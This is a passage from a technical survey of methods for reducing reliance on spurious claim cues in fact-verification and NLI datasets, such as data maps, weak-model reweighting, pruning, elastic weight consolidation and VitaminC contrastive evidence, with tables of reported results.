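Repeating the rounds seems to matter. Le Bras and colleagues also removed the most predictable examples in one pass with a single model, keeping as many examples as the full procedure did. RoBERTa then scored 72.1%, almost ten points higher than after the full procedure, which suggests the single pass left more cues in place.

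### Data maps

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) ranks examples by how a model's predictions change during ordinary training, so it needs no separate classifiers. After each of $E$ passes through the data (epochs), it records the probability $p_{i,e}$ that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. The mean is the example's confidence and the standard deviation is its variability:

$$\mu_i=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_{i,e},\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_{i,e}-\mu_i)^2}.$$

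A plot of confidence against variability is a data map. It has three main regions, shown here with invented probabilities over four epochs.

| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

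A shortcut example would usually fall in the first row. A conflicting example would fall in the second if the model follows the cue at first but later gets the example right, or in the third if it never does. Mislabelled examples also collect in the third row. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, found one in SNLI, where "Two dogs are outside" is labelled a contradiction of "Two beige dogs are playing in the snow".

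Keeping only the ambiguous examples is therefore a compromise, because it drops most shortcut examples and labelling errors but also the conflicting examples the model never learned. *Dataset Cartography* compared training on the easiest, hardest and most ambiguous thirds of several datasets. The ambiguous third gave the most consistent results on familiar and unfamiliar data. However, training failed when the ambiguous subset was 17% of the data or less, so a model seems to need some easy examples to start learning. The datasets cover NLI, question answering and pronoun puzzles, but not fact verification.

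Bishnu and Gondoputro repeated the comparison on SNLI with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa.

| Training data | SNLI test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All examples | 89.8 |
| Most ambiguous third | 88.9 |
| Random third | 87.9 |
| Easiest third | 82.9 |
| Hardest third | 58.6 |
| A third, half ambiguous and half hardest | 40.2 |

This test is described as out-of-distribution, but it comes from the same collection as the training data and carries the same cues. The scores show that removing two thirds of SNLI can cause little loss of in-distribution accuracy, whether the examples are chosen at random or not. But a filter can fail badly if it keeps only the examples that are hardest for a model.

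Data maps normally describe a model that is given the whole input. A claim-only version would track a claim-only model's probabilities across epochs. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) do this for NLI with a hypothesis-only model. They average the probabilities over epochs because such a model eventually memorises nearly all its training labels.

### Using a weak model to find the shortcuts

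A third approach relies on the tendency of limited models to learn shortcuts first. Sanh and colleagues fine-tune TinyBERT, a two-layer model with 4 million parameters, on the same data as the main model, which has 110 million. TinyBERT receives the whole input, and its frozen predictions replace those of a claim-only model in the product of experts. This method changes how much each example counts in training but doesn't remove any.

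Sanh and colleagues examined what the weak model had learned from MNLI by categorizing 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment when the two sentences shared many words. The researchers had not specified either cue, and a hypothesis-only model could not have learned the second, which depends on the premise.

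On FEVER, they averaged six runs of each method:

| Model | FEVER (%) | FEVER Symmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 85.61 | 55.13 |
| TinyBERT, the weak model | 69.43 | 43.10 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.97 | 59.95 |
| BERT-base, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 85.29 | 57.86 |

TinyBERT's 43.10% is close to the score expected from a model that ignores the evidence. If such a model gets 69.43% of FEVER's supported and refuted claims right, the formula $(2-a)/3$ from the discussion of FEVER Symmetric predicts 43.5%. The weak model therefore seems to have acted almost like a claim-only model, even though it had the evidence.

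Product of experts raised accuracy by 4.8 points on FEVER Symmetric and lowered it by 3.6 on FEVER. The gain is similar to those from frozen claim-only models, but only about half of what Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got by training a claim-only branch alongside the main model. Adding the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on FEVER but removed almost half of the gain on FEVER Symmetric.

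The weak model must not be too capable. If it has learned to compare the two sentences, product of experts discourages the main model from learning the comparison. Sanh and colleagues tried larger weak models on MNLI, up to 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs without entailment, but only 3% of those with entailment and 28% of MNLI examples. It had apparently learned to reject entailment whenever the words overlapped.

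Utama and colleagues train their weak model, a copy of the main model, for a few epochs on a small sample, instead of using a smaller model. To check that such a model would pick up shortcuts, they added a code to 30% of MNLI's examples that stood for a label, usually the correct one. Early in training, BERT got nearly all test examples right when the code matched the correct label and nearly all wrong when it didn't.

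Since this weak model may detect several cues at once, it can down-weight a large part of the data. Utama and colleagues soften its predictions as training proceeds, which they call annealing. At step $t$ of $T$, they replace the weak model's probability $q_k$ for label $k$ with

$$\frac{q_k^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_j q_j^{\alpha_t}},\qquad \alpha_t=1-\frac{t}{T}(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the final value of $\alpha_t$. With two labels, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 when $\alpha_t=0.5$, so an example with weight $1-q_y$ goes from 0.10 to 0.25. Setting $a=0$ would end in ordinary training, with the risk that the main model picks the shortcut up again. On MNLI, annealing raised the accuracy of product of experts from 80.7% to 81.9%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs without entailment fell from 55.2% to 47.1%.

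The BERT baseline scored 63.1% on FEVER Symmetric, which is consistent with the newer version of the test, which has 712 pairs. Without annealing, the weak model raised this to 65.6% with example reweighting, 65.3% with product of experts and 66.1% with confidence regularization. Gains of two to three points are hard to distinguish from noise on a test of this size.

Utama and colleagues conclude that their method works as well as methods that know the cue in advance, but one of the comparisons they rely on is unsound. In their table, product of experts with a claim-only model scores 66.2%, a gain of 3.1 points over the same 63.1% baseline. That score comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose own baseline was 56.49%, probably on the older version of the test.

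### The case against filtering

Reif and Schwartz argue that filtering hides shortcuts from researchers without getting rid of them. Models can use correlations too faint for a filter to detect, and training on filtered data does not reliably improve generalization. Removing the obvious cues also makes it harder to measure whether a model relies on those that remain. Reif and Schwartz prefer to strengthen the shortcuts in the training data and then test whether a model can overcome them.

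To do this, they remove conflicting examples from the training set and shortcut examples from the test set. They identify conflicting examples in three ways. The first selects examples in the hard-to-learn region of a data map. The second selects examples on which a model that sees only part of the input has low confidence. The third groups examples by their embeddings and selects those whose label is in the minority within their group.

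The MNLI results are for RoBERTa-large. Both reduced training sets contain 79% of the data.

| Training data | Ordinary test (%) | Hypothesis-only model fails (%) | Minority label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 90.4 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Random subset | 90.3 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Conflicting examples removed | 88.4 | 68.2 | 50.5 |

Removing a fifth of the data at random has no visible effect. Removing the same amount of conflicting examples lowers the score by only two points on the ordinary test, but by 11 to 21 points on the conflicting test examples. On the HANS pairs without entailment, the model trained without minority examples falls from 56.5% to 2.9%. Much of the model's resistance to shortcuts therefore comes from a small share of the training data, and a filter that mistakenly deletes conflicting examples would greatly weaken it.

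Reif and Schwartz also put the minority examples back gradually. Returning 20% of them, about 4% of MNLI, closed roughly half of the gap. Further additions brought smaller gains, and even returning 70% did not restore the original score.

They then tried to repair the damage without adding data. On the minority examples of MNLI, weak-model reweighting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training on the most ambiguous third raised it to 51.4%. On QQP, the dataset of paired questions, the two methods raised a score of 31.3% by 1.8 and 1.2 points, respectively. The full training set gave 73.5%. Filtering and reweighting can give more weight to conflicting examples, but they can't supply examples the dataset lacks.

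This setting is harsher than FEVER, where about one in six claims with "did not" has a label other than Refuted. The argument is also mainly about evaluating models. Reif and Schwartz do not recommend collecting biased data on purpose, and someone building a verifier could filter its training set and still use their splits to compare methods. Their evidence comes from NLI and paraphrase detection.

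There is good evidence, though, that cues survive careful curation. Annotators wrote the examples in Adversarial NLI specifically to defeat existing models, yet removing the dataset's minority examples from training lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the corresponding test examples from 44.3% to 12.3%. Removing a random subset of the same size had almost no effect.

### Recent work on pruning

Machine learning researchers select small subsets of training data, often called coresets, to save computation. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tests how this affects reliance on shortcuts, using five methods for scoring examples and five rules for selecting them on ten image and text datasets. Its main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. Subsets that gave similar average accuracy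 often differed widely on this measure, and the results depended on the scoring method, selection rule and subset size.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, offer an explanation. They analyse a simplified network with two labels, in which a share $\alpha$ of the examples follows the cue. If the cue has strength $\beta_s$ and the real features have strength $\beta_c$, the cue dominates early training when

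$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

This happens if a cue that holds 83% of the time is at least about 1.5 times as strong as the real features. During that period, examples that follow the cue have a low loss and examples that conflict with it have a high loss, however easy or hard the real features are. So any difficulty score that rises with the loss mostly reflects whether an example fits the cue.

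That makes shortcut examples easier to find, but it does little to identify which of them are worth keeping. Fazla and Hashemi train two networks to separate the two kinds of difficulty. The first gives extra weight to the examples with the lowest loss, so it learns mainly the cue. They then freeze it and train the second in combination with it, much as in product of experts, so that the second learns mainly the real features. Each example gets two scores, which are its average losses over training in the two networks. Their filter first keeps examples with high average loss in the cue network, then fills the remaining places using the second network's scores.

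The method was tested only on images. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the background is the cue. Using the method to select 10% of the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Selecting 10% at random gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.2%.

*Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* tests pruning training examples by difficulty scores for sexism detection in text. The dataset includes counterfactual examples designed to avoid spurious correlations.

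In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a few of the examples that contain it, and they remove only those. Fazla and Hashemi describe the harmful examples as combining a simple cue with real features that are hard to learn. In FEVER, such an example would be a refuted claim that contains "did not" and whose evidence takes several steps of reasoning to apply. A similar claim that the evidence plainly contradicts can also teach the model to compare claim and evidence. AFLite with embeddings of the full input would instead tend to remove the plain example first and keep the difficult one.

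## What filtering costs and how the loss can be reduced

Methods that weaken claim cues often raise accuracy on FEVER Symmetric and lower it on FEVER's own development set. The drop can have four causes: the cue helps predict labels in the development set, the model has less data to learn from, the discarded examples also helped it learn to use evidence, and wrong labels make up more of the remaining data. Losing accuracy that came from the cue matters little to a fact-checker. The other three causes make the verifier worse at its job, but there are ways to reduce their effects.

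### A test that rewards the cue

Suppose that 80% of the claims in a test follow the cue and 20% conflict with it. FEVER is close to this split, since Thorne and Vlachos's claim-only RoBERTa correctly labelled 79.1% of the dataset's supported and refuted claims. The accuracies below are invented.

| Verifier | Claims that follow the cue (%) | Claims that conflict with it (%) | Test as collected (%) | Balanced test (%) |
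|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the cue | 95 | 50 | 86.0 | 72.5 |
| Relies more on evidence | 88 | 70 | 84.4 | 79.0 |

The verifier that relies more on evidence scores 1.6 points lower on the original test set, but 6.5 points higher when claims that follow the cue are as common as claims that don't. The other verifier scores higher only when more than about 74% of claims follow the cue.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) proves that, even in linear regression, adding a spurious feature to the ones a model already uses can improve its predictions on familiar data and worsen them on unfamiliar data.

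The reward for following a cue shrinks as a verifier gets better at reading evidence. Suppose it settles a share $r$ of two-label claims from the evidence, and the cue gives the right answer for a share $s$ of the rest. Following the cue on those claims instead of guessing adds

$$(1-r)\left(s-\tfrac12\right)$$

to its accuracy. With $s=0.8$, that is nine points if $r=0.7$ but only three if $r=0.9$. When a strong verifier loses much more than this after filtering, something besides the cue is probably responsible.

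### Having less data

The accuracy lost by training on less data depends on the dataset. In *Dataset Cartography*, training RoBERTa-large on a random third of the data lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 91.3% on SNLI and from 90.2% to 89.8% on MNLI. On the smaller WinoGrande, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 73.3%. Training on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande instead gave 78.7%, so choosing examples well can recover most of the lost accuracy.

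A badly chosen subset can lower a model's performance far more than the reduction in data alone. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found one such subset when they used a bag-of-words model to identify forgettable MNLI examples, meaning those the model never learned or later forgot. They also trained BERT-base on subsets selected by two stronger models, again comparing them with random subsets of the same size.

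| Model that selected the examples | Examples | MNLI, selected (%) | MNLI, random (%) | HANS, selected (%) | HANS, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 17,748 | 49.6 | 74.7 | 37.9 | 50.8 |
| BiLSTM, a small recurrent network | 46,740 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 54.0 | 51.3 |
| Bag of words | 63,390 | 68.2 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 51.8 |

With all the examples, BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI and 63.1% on HANS. Having fewer examples therefore explains 9.8 points of the MNLI loss for BERT's own selection, and the choice of examples explains another 25.1. (One sentence in the paper gives 37.9% as the MNLI score for that selection, but its table lists this as the HANS score.)

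Losing an inflated score can't fully explain these drops, because accuracy also falls on HANS, where relying on the cue doesn't help. The results also get worse as the model used to select examples gets stronger. A bag-of-words model may get an example wrong only because it ignores word order, but an example that BERT fails to learn is more likely to be very hard or wrongly labelled.

In *Dataset Cartography*, RoBERTa-large did much better with hard examples. Trained on the hardest third of SNLI, it reached 91.8% accuracy, slightly more than with a random third. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because RoBERTa-large is a stronger model than BERT and its subset had about ten times as many examples as BERT's selection from MNLI. Smaller subsets caused trouble in that paper too. Training on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande succeeded only when easy examples replaced a few of the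 ambiguous ones. The easy examples also improved accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on unfamiliar data.

### What the easy examples teach

Down-weighting assumes that when a biased model, such as a claim-only model, gets an example right, the main model will use the same shortcut on it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They compared a normally trained BERT-base, the main model, with two biased models: a BERT-base given only the hypothesis or claim, and the small TinyBERT, given the whole input.

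They looked only at easy examples, the ones that both the main model and the biased model classified correctly, and checked whether the two models relied on the same words:

1. Delete one token (a word or part of a word) from the input and record how far the logit for the correct label falls. For a model $f$, an input $x$ with label $y$ and a token $x_j$, this effect is $e_f(x_j)=f(x)_y-f(x\setminus x_j)_y$.
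2. Repeat this for every token and for both models. If the biased model sees only the claim, use only the claim's tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of effects. It is high when the same tokens matter most to both models.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, count the example as one that the models treat differently.

To set the threshold, two annotators used the lists of effects to judge whether the two models had relied on similar parts of the input. They did this for 250 easy examples in each of the four combinations of dataset and biased model, and agreed on 88% to 90% of the examples they both labelled. When every example labelled similar was paired with every example labelled different, the similar one had the higher cosine similarity in 93% to 97% of pairs.

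The annotators' judgements support using cosine similarity to summarise the lists. But they worked from the same lists, so they could not check whether deleting words reveals how a model reaches its answer.

| Dataset | Biased model | Easy examples, share of all (%) | Treated differently, share of easy (%) | Treated differently, share of all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Hypothesis only | 54.8 | 32.0 | 18 |
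| MNLI | TinyBERT | 62.0 | 32.4 | 20 |
| FEVER | Claim only | 63.1 | 30.0 | 19 |
| FEVER | TinyBERT | 66.6 | 49.5 | 33 |

In one FEVER example, the biased model relied on a negative word in the claim, while the main model also used the conflict between "podcast" in the claim and "film" in the evidence. A filter that removed this example would also remove training in comparing claims with evidence, which a verifier needs to do.

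Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting wastes training data. They caution that a main model that treats an example differently may be following another cue. The 30% and 49.5% figures for FEVER therefore don't measure how many easy examples teach a model to use evidence.

The method can also fail to detect when a model uses evidence well. A negation in the claim should affect a perfect verifier's prediction as much as a claim-only model's, so comparing only the claim's tokens could make the two models look alike.

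This may partly explain the differences between labels. On FEVER, the examples that the models treated differently were most often Supported and least often Refuted. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest down-weighting Supported examples less. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the Refuted examples are useless.

### Keeping some of the ordinary loss

In a follow-up, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, built the comparison into training. They mix the product-of-experts loss $L_{\text{PoE}}$, which lets the biased model's prediction reduce an example's influence, with the ordinary loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

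$$L=\rho^*L_{\text{PoE}}+\alpha(1-\rho^*)L_{\text{CE}},\qquad \rho^*=\rho^{\,r_y^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two models' word importances, computed from gradients instead of deletions, and $r_y$ is the combined probability of the correct label. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the mix. If the combined prediction is confident and correct, $\rho^*$ is close to $\rho$, so an easy example keeps more of its ordinary loss when the models give its words different importance. If the combined prediction is wrong, $\rho^*$ moves towards one and the product-of-experts loss dominates.

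They also reran earlier methods using the methods' published code. All scores are averages over six seeds, and the FEVER Symmetric scores are for the older version with 717 pairs.

| Training method for BERT-base | FEVER (%) | FEVER Symmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.19 | 56.51 |
| Debiased focal loss, rerun | 80.48 | 65.13 |
| Product of experts, claim-only branch, rerun | 84.43 | 64.28 |
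| Product of experts, TinyBERT, rerun | 80.08 | 62.72 |
| The same plus ordinary loss, rerun | 85.29 | 62.55 |
| Product of experts, frozen claim-only BERT, plus ordinary loss | 86.09 | 65.18 |
| The same with word similarity | 85.48 | 66.97 |

The full method gains more than ten points on FEVER Symmetric without losing accuracy on FEVER. The similarity scores account for only 1.8 points of that gain. The standard error of that difference, based on variation between seeds, is about 1.2 points, so the simpler mixture without them may be just as good.

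Mixing in the ordinary loss reduced Sanh and colleagues' gain on FEVER Symmetric by almost half, but barely reduced it in the rerun. A method's reported drawbacks can evidently depend on implementation details.

Sanh and colleagues' MNLI results also suggest that models trained with product of experts alone miss something useful in the easy examples. On MNLI's hard examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, product of experts scored 76.5%, slightly below the 77.0% from ordinary training. Adding the ordinary loss, which gives easy examples more influence, raised the score to 77.6%. If easy examples had taught only the shortcut, the score should have fallen. The differences are small, though, at one or two standard deviations between runs.

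### Wrong labels

A filter that removes predictable examples tends to keep wrong labels, because a wrong label is hard to predict. Take again the 100 FEVER claims containing "did not", 83 of them labelled Refuted, and suppose that two of the other 17 should also have been labelled Refuted. These two mislabelled claims are 2% of the original 100. If a filter removes all 83 claims labelled Refuted, the mislabelled claims make up 12% of what remains. If all 100 claims are kept and the two groups are given equal total weight, the mislabelled claims carry 6% of the weight.

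In *Dataset Cartography*, the hard-to-learn region, where mislabelled examples collect, is sparser for WinoGrande than for SNLI, perhaps because WinoGrande's creators checked the labels more carefully.

*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022), which studies images, reports that earlier debiasing methods are vulnerable to noisy labels. These methods emphasise an example when a biased model has a high loss on its given label or predicts a different label. Either can happen because the cue is misleading or because the label is wrong, so the methods can amplify labelling errors.

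*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) describes an extreme case with coloured digits. Every digit has the colour of its class, and 1% of the images get a random label. The only images that conflict with the colour are the mislabelled ones, so a method that gives more weight to conflicting images can only amplify errors. One debiasing method reached its best accuracy at the start of training, before it had noticeably increased the weight of those images. FEVER is a milder case because it has many correctly labelled examples that conflict with its shortcuts.

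Avoiding the most extreme examples can reduce the loss. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* ranks examples by difficulty, measured as the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the given label. Training on the hardest 40% of MNLI gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 60.5% for a random 40% and 65.6% for a sample spread across all levels of difficulty. On some image datasets, dropping the hardest 3% before selecting the next hardest improved results for very small subsets that had otherwise performed very poorly.

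On two image datasets, the study built small subsets with the same number of examples from each combination of label and cue. Even with the cue balanced this way, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. The hardest examples could be mislabelled or too unusual to learn from, but these results don't show which.

A claim-only model is a poor tool for finding wrong labels in fact-verification data, because it also gives low scores to correctly labelled conflicting examples. A verifier that sees the evidence can in principle tell these from mislabelled examples, since the evidence supports only the correct labels. But Fazla and Hashemi warn that the verifier's loss may still mostly reflect the cue, so one that has already been debiased would probably be safer.

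### Training on everything first

Models trained only on the forgettable examples did badly, but those examples were useful in a second stage of training. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained each model on the whole dataset for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples for three more at a lower learning rate, which for FEVER was a quarter of the first. The model can therefore use every example to learn to compare claims with evidence before it concentrates on those that are more likely to conflict with a cue.

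These are the FEVER results with the 76,368 examples that the bag-of-words model selected. The FEVER Symmetric scores are for the 717 pairs.

| Model | FEVER, before (%) | FEVER, after (%) | FEVER Symmetric, before (%) | FEVER Symmetric, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.1 | 87.1 | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| BERT-large | 86.9 | 86.5 | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| XLNet-base | 86.4 | 87.5 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
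| XLNet-large | 88.2 | 88.7 | 68.8 | 75.3 |

All four models improved on FEVER Symmetric after filtering. The large ones gained 8.1 and 6.5 points, while BERT-base gained 3.3, which on its own could almost be noise. Only BERT-large lost accuracy on FEVER. Confidence regularization also avoided a loss on FEVER, and it gave BERT-base a similar gain on FEVER Symmetric.

At least on MNLI, extra training alone does not explain the improvement. The second stage raised BERT's HANS score from 62.9% to 70.5%, while training on the same number of random examples raised it only to 63.6%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues do not report this control for FEVER. A bag-of-words model trained mostly on supported claims probably gets the rarer labels wrong more often, so its forgettable examples may have a more even mix of labels. This could again explain part of the gain.

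The second stage lowered accuracy on two other datasets, from 84.4% to 83.1% on MNLI and from 90.9% to 89.0% on QQP, a dataset of paired questions. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8% on PAWS, a test of question pairs with misleading word overlap. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues think that noisy labels in QQP may explain part of the loss.

The choice of weak model also determines which cues lose their influence. Selecting training examples with a bag-of-words model did not improve the score on MNLI's hard examples, but using a hypothesis-only BiLSTM raised it from 76.5% to 78.0%. For claim cues in FEVER, the natural equivalent would be a claim-only model.

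### Protecting what the model has learned

A second stage of training can make a model forget what it learned in the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Thorne and Vlachos studied a severe case, in which they trained verifiers on FEVER and then on about 700 tuning pairs from FEVER Symmetric. Those pairs contain no claims labelled NEI, so the second stage doesn't train the model to keep using that label.

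Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most in the first stage. If $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on FEVER, the second stage minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{FT}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new pairs and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on FEVER are to weight $i$. Thorne and Vlachos approximate it by squaring the gradients on a sample of about 2,000 FEVER examples, and recompute it before each epoch.

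If $F_i$ is 100 times larger for one weight than for another, moving it the same distance adds 100 times as much to the penalty. Training can therefore change the weights that matter little on FEVER without adding much to the penalty. Setting every $F_i$ to one gives L2 regularization, which penalizes changes to all weights equally.

| Second stage | BERT, FEVER (%) | BERT, Symmetric (%) | RoBERTa, FEVER (%) | RoBERTa, Symmetric (%) |
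|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| None, new pairs mixed into FEVER | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

For BERT, ordinary fine-tuning gained 12.3 points on FEVER Symmetric but lost 8.1 on FEVER. EWC recovered 3.4 of the lost points and gave up two of the gained ones, while L2 recovered only 1.1 of the lost points. The results for RoBERTa are similar. EWC also takes little compute. Estimating the Fisher values took about 25 seconds and fine-tuning took under two and a half minutes on one graphics card.

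A drop of 4.7 points remains for BERT, and a stronger EWC penalty might reduce it. Thorne and Vlachos chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the new pairs, without considering accuracy on FEVER. When they varied the settings, EWC gave higher FEVER accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning at the same accuracy on FEVER Symmetric. Adding NEI examples to the second stage might also help, since that stage lacks the label.

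EWC partly works against debiasing because its penalty also discourages changes to the weights that the model uses to follow shortcut cues. The Fisher values in the penalty are computed from FEVER, which contains those cues. This may be one reason why accuracy on FEVER Symmetric falls slightly.

For RoBERTa, mixing the new pairs into the training set gave more than two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning with no loss on FEVER, although the result varied more between seeds.

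Thorne and Vlachos also tested EWC on NLI, using second-stage examples about antonyms, all labelled contradiction. Without EWC, an ESIM model learned to predict only contradiction, and its MNLI accuracy fell almost to chance. With a suitable EWC penalty, it learned the antonym examples nearly perfectly and lost less MNLI accuracy. When the second-stage examples tested numerical reasoning and had less imbalanced labels, MNLI accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4% without EWC and to 76.8% with it.

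### When the loss is real

Splitting the ordinary test set into examples that follow the cue and examples that conflict with it helps show what a model has lost. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did this for word overlap in MNLI, where high overlap between premise and hypothesis suggests entailment. The scores are for BERT-base before and after the second stage on the bag-of-words selection.

| MNLI examples | Relation to the cue | Before (%) | After (%) |
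|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | Follow it | 89.9 | 85.1 |
| Entailment, low overlap | Conflict with it | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Not entailment, high overlap | Conflict with it | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| Not entailment, low overlap | Follow it | 84.6 | 85.0 |

Accuracy falls for entailment and rises for everything else, so the model seems to have become less likely to answer "entailment" in general. If it had only stopped using the cue, accuracy would have fallen in both rows where the cue points to the correct label and risen in both rows where it points to the wrong one. The changes are larger where overlap is high, which suggests that the model also relies less on the cue. The overall drop of 1.3 points is therefore partly the loss of an inflated score and partly the result of a shift away from "entailment".

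The HANS results support this reading. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT could already separate entailment from non-entailment fairly well before the second stage, but only with a very high probability threshold for "entailment". After that stage, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best. Some of the gain on HANS therefore came from a shift in the best threshold, not from a better understanding of the sentences.

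They do not report the same split for FEVER, but it would be easy to make with a claim-only model. If the filtered model scored lower only on the claims that the claim-only model gets right, and higher on those it gets wrong, the drop would mostly be the loss of an inflated score. If it also scored lower on the claims that the claim-only model gets wrong, the loss would be real, as it was for BERT trained only on forgettable examples. If its score on those claims did not change, training on a random subset of the same size could show whether the model just has too little data. Scores for each label would reveal a shift like the one in MNLI.

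The same test is less informative when the filter has also changed the test set, as AFLite had when Le Bras and colleagues measured a 30-point drop on SNLI.

Whether an inflated score matters in practice depends on the claims the verifier is used to check. FEVER's negations come from annotators' habits, so there is little reason to expect negation to predict whether the claims people want checked are true. A cue that did predict this would raise accuracy on those claims too, but a verifier that relied on it would still give the old verdict after the evidence changed, as with Simona Halep's Wimbledon title.

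## Adding contrasting evidence or correcting at test time

Filtering and reweighting can only use examples already in the dataset, and FEVER never pairs the same claim with one piece of evidence that supports it and another that refutes it.

Suppose a training set does contain such a pair, with one piece of evidence that refutes the claim and one that supports it. A model that ignores the evidence must give Refuted the same probability $p$ both times, so its total loss is

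$$-\log p-\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it is 1.39. If the model has learned to give Refuted a probability of 0.83 when a claim contains "did not", the loss rises to 1.96. Following the cue is now worse than guessing, and only a model that uses the evidence can get below 1.39.

### Contrasting evidence from Wikipedia's edit history

When an editor corrects or updates a fact on Wikipedia, one version of the sentence often supports a claim that the other refutes. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used such edits to build the dataset VitaminC. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a BERT classifier to select edits that probably changed a fact. Annotators examined 304,671 of these and found a factual change in 107,056.

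Where possible, a team of 70 then wrote two claims for each change, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so one claim was that sales were below 5 million and the other that they were above it. Each claim was also paired with the sentence that did not support it, and the label for that pair was NEI if the sentence did not contradict the claim outright.

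This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. About half of the claims in a small sample concerned numbers, which change often, so the researchers added 163,180 pairs on more general facts. Annotators made these by rewriting FEVER evidence by hand, much as in FEVER Symmetric. When three more annotators labelled 2,000 pairs, agreement was slightly higher than for FEVER, with a Fleiss kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.71 against 0.68.

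A claim-only model scores 50% on the pairs from real edits, the same as always answering Supported. It could hardly have scored higher, because each claim appears once as Supported and once as Refuted or NEI. The score therefore doesn't show whether a claim's wording still predicts if its other label is Refuted or NEI.

In the table below, the adversarial test consists of supported and refuted claims from FEVER 2.0. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when given contrasting evidence. Each FEVER Symmetric score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 712, so these scores come from the newer version.

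| Model | Training data | FEVER (%) | FEVER Symmetric, 712 pairs (%) | Adversarial (%) | Changed verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | FEVER | 95.1 | 81.2 | 62.0 | 55.5 |
| ALBERT-base | FEVER and MNLI | 95.6 | 85.7 | 64.0 | 61.9 |
| ALBERT-base | VitaminC | 74.6 | 90.2 | 71.4 | 84.1 |
| ALBERT-base | FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2 | 91.6 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER | 96.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
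| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 90.9 |

Adding VitaminC to the training data raised ALBERT-base's score on FEVER Symmetric by 10.4 points and lowered its FEVER score by less than a point. Adding MNLI, which is also large but has no pairs of contrasting evidence, raised the Symmetric score by 4.5 points. In another experiment, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay kept the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced more and more of FEVER with VitaminC. Scores on both unfamiliar tests kept rising, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more data.

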